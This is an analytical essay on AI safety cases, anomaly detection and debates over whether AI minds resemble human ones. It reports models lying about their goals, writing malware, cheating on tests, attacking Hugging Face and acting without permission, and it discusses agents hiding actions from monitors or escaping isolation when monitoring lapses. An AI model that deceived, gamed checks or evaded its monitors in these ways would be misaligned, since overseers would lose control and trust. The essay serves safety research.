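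ARC hopes to base its explanations on reasoning that treats quantities as independent until someone finds a connection between them. It doesn't expect to prove why a complex predictor shows objects persisting over time, but thinks a weaker explanation should be possible. One technique works through the network, calculating how its internal quantities vary together, to estimate how the output varies. Unlike the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, such an estimate wouldn't need a near miss among the tests.

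An undiscovered common cause can make the estimate badly wrong, as it can in Bengio and colleagues' argument about 40 separate errors. If the cause moves all 100 parts together and is equally likely to push either way, the network fails half the time. The estimate is therefore an informed guess, and its reliability depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for connections between the parts. ARC's proposal was a research plan, and ARC warned that finding the explanations for a real model would be difficult and might be impossible.

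### Who decides what is normal?

None of these detectors requires the mechanism it flags to be named or humanlike. But people choose the trusted episodes, and Keenan and colleagues point out that those people have to trust the mechanisms behind the outputs as well as the outputs. Engineers can check that the assistant's code worked. If they conclude from the assistant's sensible explanation that it also had good reasons for writing the code that way, they are assuming that the assistant resembles a person.

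A harmful mechanism that is already active in the trusted episodes counts as normal. Keenan and colleagues tested a mild version of this by putting backdoored images into the trusted set of an image classifier. When 5 percent of the set carried the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC of one version of their detector fell from 0.997 to 0.878. When the same share carried a different trigger, it made no difference. The detector still worked fairly well at 5 percent. But if the coding assistant had weakened a security check in every trusted episode, comparing new episodes with those would not show that anything was wrong.

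An AI with a hidden goal is a harder case. It might behave well during training to survive, then later act against its developers in pursuit of the same goal, so one could say that it acts for the same reason throughout. ARC replies that the detector should look at what makes the outputs vary. In the trusted episodes, the AI's answers vary with its information about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it starts to deceive, its answers begin to vary with its strategy. ARC hopes that a detector could pick up this change even though both kinds of answer involve the same parts of the network. The backdoor experiments don't test this, because the planted response is separate from the model's ordinary work. Keenan and colleagues' theory of why their method works also relies on that separation. It assumes that a hidden mechanism mostly uses weight changes that ordinary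 performance doesn't depend on.

Calling a reason "different" also requires a measure of difference, and the choice of measure affects the result. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations nearly always succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 or more, but the correlation was only 0.60 with a detector based on how parts of the network affect the answer. Keenan and colleagues' average score on one set of images was 0.78 or 0.91, depending on how they calculated and combined the correlations. A full explanation of the network might not settle whether the reason is different either. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss a case in which two research groups gave plausible but contradictory explanations of the same model. Two such explanations could disagree about whether a new episode had the usual cause. Ayonrinde and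 Jaburi think compact proofs are a promising way to compare explanations.

Many of the inputs that raise alarms will also be harmless. In an image classifier trained on animals and vehicles, Keenan and colleagues found that photographs of house numbers formed their own groups, far from both the normal images and the backdoored ones. They reasonably count this as a success, since the photographs are unlike anything the model was trained on, but the photographs aren't attacks. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu of ARC, describes relating anomalies to bad behaviour as one of the core problems. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted episodes, a new way of defending the diamond could look as suspicious as tampering with the camera.

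ARC replies that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms might still do better than people at many tasks. It adds that when the worry is deception, developers may be content to examine every unfamiliar case. ARC acknowledges that this isn't enough if pausing the system would be catastrophic or if people can't judge the cases they examine.

The most ambitious reply is to use two measurements that share a cause. Suppose the coding assistant's developers record whether its tests pass and whether customers report errors. In the trusted episodes, these measurements agree because both depend on whether the code works. If the assistant invents a new way to write working code, they still agree for the same reason, so the detector should accept it. If the assistant tampers with each record separately, the tampering explains each result, but the records no longer agree because of whether the code works,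 so the detector should flag it. ARC had mostly set this idea aside in 2022 because whether it works depends on how "explanation" is defined. The method also relies on the developers to choose two measurements whose shared cause is what they care about.

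## What do these methods assume instead of human resemblance?

Any method that draws conclusions about cases nobody has examined, including ARC's detector, has to assume something about those cases, even if it assumes nothing about minds.

### Six tests and eight inputs

Suppose a system accepts only eight inputs, and its response to each is either safe or unsafe. Testers try six inputs and get six safe responses. The other two responses could both be safe, both be unsafe, or be one of each in either order. If these four possibilities are equally likely, the chance that both remaining responses are safe is one in four. It would also be one in four if all six tested responses had been unsafe.

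Treating every possible system as equally likely cancels the evidence from six clean tests. If two of the eight inputs were unsafe and the testers chose six at random, they would miss both only one time in 28. But there are 28 ways for two inputs to be unsafe and only one way for none to be, so this assumption makes two unsafe inputs 28 times as probable as none before testing. After six clean tests, the two possibilities are equally probable.

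David Hume raised the general problem in the eighteenth century. Reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the unobserved cases are similar, and past experience can't justify that assumption without relying on it. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s are a mathematical counterpart for machine learning. Roughly, they show that if every possible pattern is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average error on inputs outside their training data.

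Neither result makes tests of real systems worthless. Suppose the eight inputs are requests to the coding assistant that differ in language (Python or C), file length (short or long) and project age (new or old). If the assistant's safety depends on only one of these differences, six clean tests prove that the other two requests are safe, even if nobody knows which difference matters. For example, four requests involve C, so the six tests must include at least two of them. If safety depends on a combination of two differences, the tests can miss unsafe behavior, because the two untried requests might be the only ones about long C files.

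A real network has to handle many requests with shared calculations. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible requests of 20 tokens, so there are 2 to the power of 10⁹⁴ ways to label each one safe or unsafe. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has at most 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so it can produce only a minute fraction of those labellings. Anyone arguing that a network is safe needs to establish which requests share calculations. One option is to assume that the network resembles a human, and so that these are the requests a person would treat alike.

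### What takes the place of resemblance

A proof that covers all eight inputs leaves no case untested, but its users still assume that the machine and its surroundings will keep working as the proof describes. The other methods rely on their own assumptions.

| Method | What it assumes instead | Can people check this without reference to human minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A correct world model | Yes for code and engineered machines; no where the outcome depends on how people react |
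| Behavioural testing | Stable sampling: the tested inputs and behaviour match those in use | Partly, by comparing records of inputs and scoring real work; not for future attacks |
| Restricting access | A complete barrier | Partly, by proofs and attempted break-ins; engineers may still look only for routes a human attacker would use |
| Removing knowledge | A complete list of routes to harm | Only where physics forces every route through the same bottleneck |
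| Analysing internals | Continuity of mechanism: the causes of trusted behaviour also produce new behaviour | Partly, by measuring the network; people still choose the trusted examples |

A safety method can refer to human minds without assuming that the AI resembles one. For example, a world model that predicts how drivers react to autonomous cars has to describe the drivers' minds. This makes the model harder to check, as critics of Guaranteed Safe AI point out, but it doesn't require the car's software to resemble a driver. By contrast, a list of dangerous subjects based on known weapons assumes that the AI is like the people who might use those weapons.

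People also get more warning when some of these assumptions fail than when others do. If the coding assistant starts receiving a new kind of request, its developers can see the change in their records. A breach of a barrier may set off an alarm, though OpenAI's alarm came about a week late. People won't notice that they have missed a route to harm until someone thinks of it or an AI uses it, and a detector won't flag a harmful mechanism that was already active in the trusted examples. Relying on one of these assumptions is therefore better than assuming human resemblance only where there is more support for it.

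### The argument from alien drives

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, think there is very little support for assuming that an AI will resemble a human mind. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue in their book that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default.

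In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith reconstructed the argument as follows. Current training produces a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to rewarded behaviour. The world that would best satisfy those drives contains almost nothing that people value. A superintelligent AI could take control and bring that world about, so building one by current methods would lead to disaster. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI will most likely use up the Earth's resources and wipe out humanity, though they don't claim complete certainty.

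One argument compares training with evolution. Evolution selected early humans for passing on their genes, and they were good at it, but their descendants invented birth control once they had the technology. Similarly, an AI might be helpful in ordinary conditions because its drives happen to coincide with its users' wishes there. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* adds that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training, because it would have options nobody had before.

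Ordinary good behaviour is consistent with both strange drives and a more hopeful picture, so Yudkowsky and Soares look at unusual cases. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* describes an early version of Claude Opus 4 that lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware. A user of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it cheated on coding tasks, apologised when caught, and then cheated again in ways that were harder to spot. ChatGPT has encouraged users' delusions, although it will say that doing so is harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares think strange drives explain this inconsistency well, but they allow that the model might instead lose access to what it knows during a long conversation.

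*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* argues against the idea that learning from human writing makes an AI humanlike. It gives the example of an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She doesn't get drunk herself, and being drunk would make her predictions worse. People can predict an angry friend by imagining being angry, because they have the same kind of brain. An LLM starts without that kind of brain, so it has to find another way to predict people.

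The unusual cases show that training often fails to produce what developers intended, but cheating and flattery are familiar human failings. In the 2025 talk, Carlsmith said that nobody had yet seen an AI decide to seize power because it realised that its goals were alien to ours. The AIs that had schemed mostly seemed to want to finish a task, survive or follow some recognisable value. METR found that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about a scorer, which fits this pattern but also shows that a recognisable aim can be dangerous.

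Carlsmith complains that people count bad incidents as evidence of alien drives without counting good behaviour as evidence against them. Suppose the alien-drives view predicts misbehaviour in 60 percent of unusual cases and a rival view predicts it in 20 percent. Each unusual case in which the AI misbehaves then triples the odds in favour of the alien-drives view, and each one in which it behaves well halves them. Good behaviour on routine requests should change the odds very little, since both views predict it.

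### Refusing an action and pursuing a goal

Carlsmith thinks alien motives are quite plausible but don't make disaster inevitable. He accepts that a slightly wrong long-term goal could be catastrophic if a very powerful AI pursued it as hard as possible. But he thinks developers can aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, which mainly requires it to refuse dangerous actions, rather than one they would trust to run the world.

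Carlsmith's example is an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. A coding assistant with this value might never write a false sentence but still mislead someone by selecting which true ones to include. This would be a fault, but it would be a disaster only if the difference mattered in a situation the assistant actually met and led to catastrophe there. Carlsmith argues that Yudkowsky and Soares show at most that an alien AI will behave oddly on some inputs, which leaves both of those conditions unproven.

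Refusal also works differently from pursuing a goal. An AI that simply rejects lies wouldn't tell one now to prevent five later, as an AI whose goal was to minimise lying might. Carlsmith compares refusal to recognising cats in photographs, which a program can do reliably even if its concept of a cat is slightly wrong. Producing the most catlike image possible would depend much more on the concept being accurate. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, but they often work well enough on new photographs.

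Carlsmith dismisses the worry that too many functions fit any limited set of training data. He considers it too general, because machine-learning systems often do generalise well. This is a good reply to the eight-input example if the example is meant as a prediction about real networks. But it doesn't show that an AI will still behave safely when it first has the chance to do serious damage, and Carlsmith agrees that this needs separate evidence.

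Someone in the audience at Carlsmith's talk raised a stronger objection. An image classifier doesn't search for photographs it will misclassify, but a capable agent searches through possible plans. Suppose schmonesty permits a harmful deception in one plan out of every 10,000. An assistant that considers one plan probably won't find such a deception, but one that considers 100,000 will find about ten, and may choose one of them if it helps with the task. Carlsmith hopes that a rule for rejecting actions is less vulnerable to this kind of search than a goal is. He concedes that an AI pursuing long-term results may look for a way around any rule, and that this would be a problem even if its rules were perfectly human.

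He also concedes that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in a new case, and that an AI that deliberately hides its motives would spoil the experiments meant to find out. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on a superintelligence with strange drives and wants researchers to use earlier, weaker AIs to find an alternative. His argument is therefore most persuasive for AIs of intermediate ability whose options people can still limit, since seizing power would then be difficult and might not seem worth the risk.

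### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from human resemblance. In their persona selection model, the Assistant is a character learned from human writing. If this character becomes dangerous, they expect the causes to be familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Researchers could then use the many examples of these traits in the training data to look for them in the network.

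One odd observation supports them. Given the beginning of a thought about hiding its secret goal, Claude Opus 4 completed it by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Post-training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but making them is a stock goal of dangerous AIs in human writing.

Later experiments add more direct evidence. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training a model only on third-person stories about human characters can give the Assistant those characters' traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies persona vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that strengthen or weaken a trait. Vectors extracted early in pre-training could still change the same trait after post-training, which suggests that post-training adjusted an existing structure instead of building a new one. These results support continuity of mechanism,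 but only for traits researchers had already named.

Marks and colleagues claim only that the character is humanlike, not that the LLM simulating it is, so the actress objection doesn't refute their model. The dispute is over whether anything besides the character steers what the system does. In one example they give, an LLM trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. Each character could be humanlike and have no interest in engagement while the whole system pursued it, so an auditor who understood every character would still miss this.

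Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse characters because that is easier than building a new source of goals, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals. But training can produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in programs that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without human examples. More post-training, or work with no human precedent, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor readings, could also produce it from scratch in an LLM. *I’m bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a LessWrong post, objects that reasoning models have already improved by doing something other than simulating a character.

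The persona model is also hard to refute. When an assistant makes a mistake that no person would, Marks and colleagues suggest that the LLM is trying to portray a humanlike character and failing. That may well be true of simple arithmetic errors, but the same explanation could account for almost any failed prediction.

### What would settle it

The most useful experiments would test predictions that other views don't share. Suppose developers train the coding assistant to reply curtly to bug reports. If it has taken on the character of a curt colleague, its code reviews should become curt too, but they should stay the same if it has only learned a response to the format of bug reports. The persona model would gain support if such predictions kept succeeding as post-training grew, and lose support if researchers found structures that arose in post-training, corresponded to no character and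 controlled what the assistant pursued.

Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if an AI's strange behaviour in many unrelated situations consistently served the same unintended end, especially if the AI stopped pursuing that end only when someone was watching. The insecure-code experiments count somewhat against their view because they suggest that good traits may also occur together. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a minor positive update in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, but they doubt it matters for superintelligence, so few experiments on present models could change their minds.

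Carlsmith's view would gain support if AIs shown to have strange internal workings kept following instructions as researchers moved them further from their training conditions. He suggests giving an AI more options while holding its abilities fixed, so that a change in behaviour can't come from a change in ability. Evidence that small differences in a concept such as honesty often lead to dangerous actions would count against his view.

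Until someone settles the dispute, ignoring human resemblance discards useful evidence. Suppose that after six clean tests, the testers are 90 percent sure that the assistant has a decent character that would make its other two responses safe. If they are wrong, they treat the four possible combinations of safe and unsafe responses as equally likely. The chance that both responses are safe is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925, compared with 0.25 if they ignored its character. For an ordinary product, that is a good reason to take character into account.

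The remaining 7.5 percent chance of an unsafe response comes entirely from their doubt about the assistant's character. If the harm were catastrophic and they needed to reduce that chance to one in a million, their doubt could be no greater than about 1.3 in a million. None of the evidence for the persona model justifies anything close to that confidence, so they would need protection that still works if the assistant doesn't resemble a person.

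## Can any of these methods carry a safety case?

To show that such protection is enough, the testers would have to set out their whole argument so that others could look for flaws in it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) note that six British industries now use safety cases and work out what one might look like for an AI that could cause a catastrophe.

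### From claim to evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about one system in one setting, such as "the coding assistant will not wipe the customer database in the next year". The developers divide this into subclaims that together are meant to imply it. Two subclaims might be that the assistant can't reach the database server, and that nobody with access to the server will run a program the assistant wrote. They keep dividing until evidence can support each subclaim directly. For example, a record of failed break-in attempts would support the subclaim that the assistant can't reach the server.

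A forgotten backup connection would make the first subclaim false. The argument can also fail when both subclaims are true. For example, if the server automatically runs every file in a shared folder, a program the assistant leaves there would run without anyone starting it. Safety engineers call such conditions defeaters. They try to list defeaters in advance, and they update the safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to withdraw approval as soon as a defeater appears.

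For a large AI deployment, Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers first describe all the models, software and people involved, and state which outcomes are unacceptable. The developers then justify their assumptions about the setting, divide the deployment into smaller systems, and estimate the risk from each. Finally, they look for harm that the systems could cause together. The safety case succeeds if the total risk over a fixed period is below a threshold, such as 0.1 percent, with lower thresholds for worse outcomes.

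People who write a safety case tend to leave out dangers they haven't thought of, and reviewers may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave made a similar criticism after investigating the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that focus on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose having outside experts write a risk case to set against the developers' safety case.

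### Inability and trustworthiness

Clymer and colleagues compare an AI to someone who might steal a diamond. He won't steal it if he is an infant (inability), in jail (control), or honest (trustworthiness). The owner might also take the word of a reliable security company (deference), which for AI would mean trusting another AI's judgement.

They use "inability" only for a system that would be harmless even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. If the argument relies on restrictions, they call it control. Either way, the system can't cause the harm, whatever it is disposed to do, so both are inability arguments in the broader sense.

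In the standard inability argument, a red team lists the ways that users or the AI could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, safe tests that the AI should be able to pass if it could carry out any of those plans. The AI must fail them even after further training (fine-tuning) on examples of people doing the tasks. The developers must also argue that fine-tuning would have revealed the ability, that the AI won't acquire it while in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as the users and the AI are.

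A trustworthiness argument is that the AI could cause the harm but won't. Supporting it requires reliable tests showing that the AI has some property that rules the harm out, such as always following its developers' rules, and a reason to expect this property to last in use. The property might not last if conditions change, or if a rare input that no test included triggers very different behaviour.

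### An isolated system that returns proved code

Suppose the company runs its coding assistant on a machine with no network connection. The assistant's only job is to write a routine that converts old invoices to a new format, and it must supply a proof with the code. A program strips out all comments, and nobody reads rejected attempts, so the assistant can't persuade anyone. The safety claim is that neither the accepted routine nor the assistant will change or disclose any customer record for a year.

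The case has four premises. The failure chances are invented.

| Premise | Kind | Main evidence | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification includes every requirement the claim needs | Statistical | How often a thorough search finds gaps in similar specifications | 0.01 |
| The processor behaves as the model of the machine describes | Physical | Hardware tests and design documents | 0.001 |
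| Nothing leaves the isolated machine except the code and its proof | Physical | Inspection and attempted break-ins | 0.001 |
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | Mathematical | A proof about the checker's own code | 0.000001 |

If all four premises are true, the safety claim follows. The claim can therefore fail only if at least one of them is false, and the chance of that is at most

0.01 + 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.000001 = 0.012001.

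This limit holds even if the premises don't fail independently. If two tend to fail together, the sum counts those cases twice, so the true chance that at least one fails is lower than the sum.

A perfect checker would reduce the limit only from 0.012001 to 0.012, while halving the chance of a missing requirement would reduce it to about 0.007. To make this system safer, a company should therefore pay for another review of the specification rather than a better checker.

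None of the premises depends on how the assistant thinks, as long as 0.01 is the chance that the specification has any harmful gap. If the engineers instead used the chance that ordinary code happens to fall into a gap, they would be assuming that the assistant isn't looking for one. Counting only the gaps that human programmers had stumbled on would be a similar mistake, since an AI might search much harder.

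The argument is therefore complete without assuming that the AI resembles a human. Its risk limit of about 1.2 percent might be acceptable for an invoice converter, but it is 12 times Clymer and colleagues' example threshold for catastrophes. To get below 0.1 percent, the company would have to improve three of the four premises, because the risks from the processor and the isolation each take up the full 0.1 percent.

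### A general agent with internet access

The company now gives the assistant a web browser, an email account and money to rent servers, and asks it to keep the website running and increase sales. The new claim is that the assistant will not cause a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, within a year. The table lists the premises of an inability argument, then those of a trustworthiness argument.

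| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| The red team has found every kind of plan that could cause a catastrophe | Human resemblance, except where physics forces every plan through one bottleneck |
| An agent that fails the proxy tasks can't carry out those plans | Human resemblance |
| The agent fails the proxy tasks | Statistical |
| Training on human examples would have revealed the ability | Human resemblance |
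| The agent won't gain the ability during the year | Statistical |
| The agent behaves acceptably in broad tests | Statistical |
| It will behave the same way in situations unlike the tests | Human resemblance, or continuity of mechanism |

One proxy task that Clymer and colleagues suggest is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. An AI that can't do this presumably can't support itself on the internet either. A person who can't open an account is unlikely to run an online business, but an AI might fail because of a puzzle designed to keep out software and still be able to take over other people's accounts.

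Training on human examples has a similar weakness. It shows whether the agent can learn to do the task the way people do, but the agent may have a different method that the examples don't show. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and say researchers don't yet understand well when fine-tuning reveals an ability. An advanced AI might also resist the training to hide what it can do.

The conclusion of the inability argument is probably false anyway for a sufficiently capable agent. Clymer and colleagues expect that an AI able to do half of all mental work, measured by economic value, would have some of the dangerous abilities in their examples. They rate inability arguments as strong for weak systems but say they scale poorly to powerful ones.

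The company could fall back on trustworthiness and run 10,000 realistic tests. If the agent passed them all, the company could again put its failure rate at no more than about 0.0003 per task, but over 1,000 tasks a year, that allows up to a 26 percent chance of at least one failure. To bring that chance down to 0.1 percent, the company would need about three million tests without a failure. The results would support the safety case only if the tests matched the agent's real work.

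The developers have no well-supported figure for the last premise. Its chance of being false could be anything up to 1, so adding up the premises' chances of being false gives no useful limit on the total. A proof could establish part of the claim, such as that the agent can never spend more than its budget, but proving all of it would require a specification of catastrophe and a world model that covers everyone the agent might deal with.

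OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how good test results can mislead. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that earlier evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. This response was reasonable, but it depended on the company being able to survive the first failures.

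### How an inability argument expires

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute, divides the claim that a model can't cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks into smaller claims. Developers describe how an attack might happen, derive proxy tasks from that description, decide how to run them, and connect the results to the main claim. Companies were already doing much of this, but often left the reasoning between the steps implicit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar case, in which a system must stay below several limits on its abilities, but doesn't claim that the case would be sound, even for near-future systems.

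The inability argument gets weaker as models approach the level of ability needed to do serious harm. Suppose a model needs a score of 60 on some scale to carry out a serious attack. It scores 30 in tests, but better elicitation might add up to 15 points, and new tools might add another 10 after release. Its real ability could then be as high as 55, so the argument still works. The next model scores 45. With the same allowances, its ability could be as high as 70, so the argument fails even though the measured score is well below 60.

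The allowance for elicitation is hard to estimate because it depends on methods that nobody has tried yet. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, an experimental scaffold (software that helps a model organise its work) let the model make a program run 427 times faster, when the threshold was 100 times. Anthropic could no longer use such tests to rule out the next level of autonomous ability, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff and on their impressions of working with the model.

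OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability thresholds. A "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while a "Critical" one could introduce new ways. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber abilities in a model called Astra. From then on, OpenAI could no longer use the inability argument for Astra, although nobody had yet shown that the model had these abilities. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

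From then on, the case for releasing Astra depended on safeguards. OpenAI had planned to give a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first. Restricting access this way may reduce misuse, but the testers' work still needs other safeguards.

OpenAI later proposed requiring all developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base these thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Better reasoning could therefore make a model much more dangerous without pushing it across a threshold based on perplexity alone, so OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests.

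Anthropic often argues by comparing one model with another. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk.

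Judging a new model safe because it is less capable overall than an older one saves repeating a long analysis, but it can miss a dangerous ability. Suppose the old model scores 80 in coding and 40 in biology, and the new one scores 60 and 55. The new model has the lower average, but if the danger begins at 50 in biology, only the new model is dangerous. Inferring one ability from a general level assumes that abilities rise and fall together, as they tend to in people. Anthropic also tests some dangerous abilities separately, which partly addresses this problem. Comparing abilities also can't establish how a model will behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 judged the model's alignment risk very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

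Anthropic has been able to rule out fewer and fewer dangerous capabilities in its strongest models. *Section 2*, part of an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model probably crossed the threshold for helping with known chemical or biological weapons. The model had reached the maximum score on many of the concrete tests, so the conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low relied more on judgement. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons, but applied the protections for that level anyway. This was sensible, because the company couldn't fully trust the negative result.

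### What developers argue instead

As inability arguments stop holding, developers need evidence that their models are trustworthy. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 makes three main claims: experience with earlier models and the incentives in training give little reason to expect dangerous goals, an alignment assessment found none, and the model can't undermine that assessment. The last claim rests partly on the model's limited reliability at complex tasks. A trustworthiness argument can therefore depend on an inability argument, and lose that support as the model improves.

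A separate risk report by Anthropic also uses the model's continuity with earlier ones as evidence that it isn't deceiving its evaluators. This extends the assumption of continuity of mechanism from one model to the next. It is a reasonable starting expectation, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without permission. The tests revealed the decline and OpenAI cancelled the release, but a developer who relied on continuity alone would have missed the decline.

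OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

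The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures: penalising models that cheat, setting limits on how often they recognise tests, storing their transcripts where nobody can alter them, and automatically pausing a run when a monitor detects danger. The guidelines apply only to this kind of training, not to a model's later use. The measures are good practices, but a safety case can rely on them only if developers state what each one prevents and how likely it is to fail.

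The blogger thezvi thinks that full adoption would be a great improvement but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries in particular that OpenAI relies on listing the remaining risks, since a list can't include a risk nobody has thought of.

An outside review that OpenAI agreed to in November comes closer to the form of a safety case. Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company examining four claims. The claims, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are that training didn't encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

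The second and third claims depend on the fourth, because finding no attempts means little if investigators couldn't have recognised one. The fourth depends on the model reasoning in a form that monitors can interpret. That may be true of today's models, which write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, but it would be hard to defend for a model that planned using concepts no person understood.

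### Do combined methods fail independently?

Developers increasingly rely on several safeguards at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that if one safeguard fails, others should prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. OpenAI doesn't yet fully trust alignment during training, so it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring at that stage. Since the Hugging Face attack, it no longer trusts isolation alone.

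The invoice case fails if any one premise is false, so the chances of a false premise add up. With layered safeguards, harm can occur only if every safeguard fails. If two safeguards each fail one time in 100, and do so independently, both fail one time in 10,000. If they always fail together, both fail one time in 100, and the second safeguard adds no protection. If a shared cause disables both one time in 200, a double failure is at least 50 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

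Shared causes of failure are easy to find. A monitor built from the same model as the agent may have the same blind spots. If the same experts design a data filter and the test of whether it worked, both may miss the same route to harm. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. An agent that escaped while using such a flaw would have defeated both isolation and monitoring. A capable agent can also make independent failures coincide by waiting until the monitor is down before it tries to escape.

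Safeguards can also fail together because they all assume that the AI resembles a human. In the safety case for the internet agent, the list of dangerous plans, the choice of proxy tasks and the training on human examples all depend on this assumption. If there is a 5 percent chance that the agent's abilities are organised very differently from a person's, there could be a 5 percent chance that all three fail together. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same assumption wouldn't reduce that risk much.

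A proof and a disconnected cable are less likely to fail together than two similar safeguards, because an error in the proof's specification won't reconnect the cable. But if the isolation depends on software that was proved correct using the same model of the processor, one mistake in that model could defeat both. No one seems to have published measurements of how often the safeguards on a frontier AI fail together, so nobody can justify multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often they all fail. Without more evidence, the safe assumption is that the combination fails as often as its most reliable layer.

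### Is a partial guarantee worth having?

A guarantee can be useful even if it covers only some of the ways a system could cause harm. Suppose the internet agent has a 5 percent chance of causing a serious incident in a year, with 3 percentage points coming from changes to files it shouldn't touch and 2 from everything else. A proof that it can't write outside its folder would remove nearly all of those 3 points. It would also let the company's reviewers spend their time on the dangers that remain.

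The objection is that a partial guarantee may encourage people to take more risks. After seeing the proof, the company might let the agent do three times as much work without supervision. If the remaining risk grows in proportion, it rises from 2 percent to about 6. The company is then worse off than before, even though the proof is still valid. People could also think the proof covers the whole system, especially if an advertisement calls the agent "provably safe".

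The guarantee is still worth having, though this is a good reason to control how people use it. A safety case helps because it specifies the system, setting and period its claim covers. Clymer and colleagues would require a new assessment before a developer extends the period. The company should also require one before giving the agent more work, since the proof about its folder doesn't limit how much the other risks grow.
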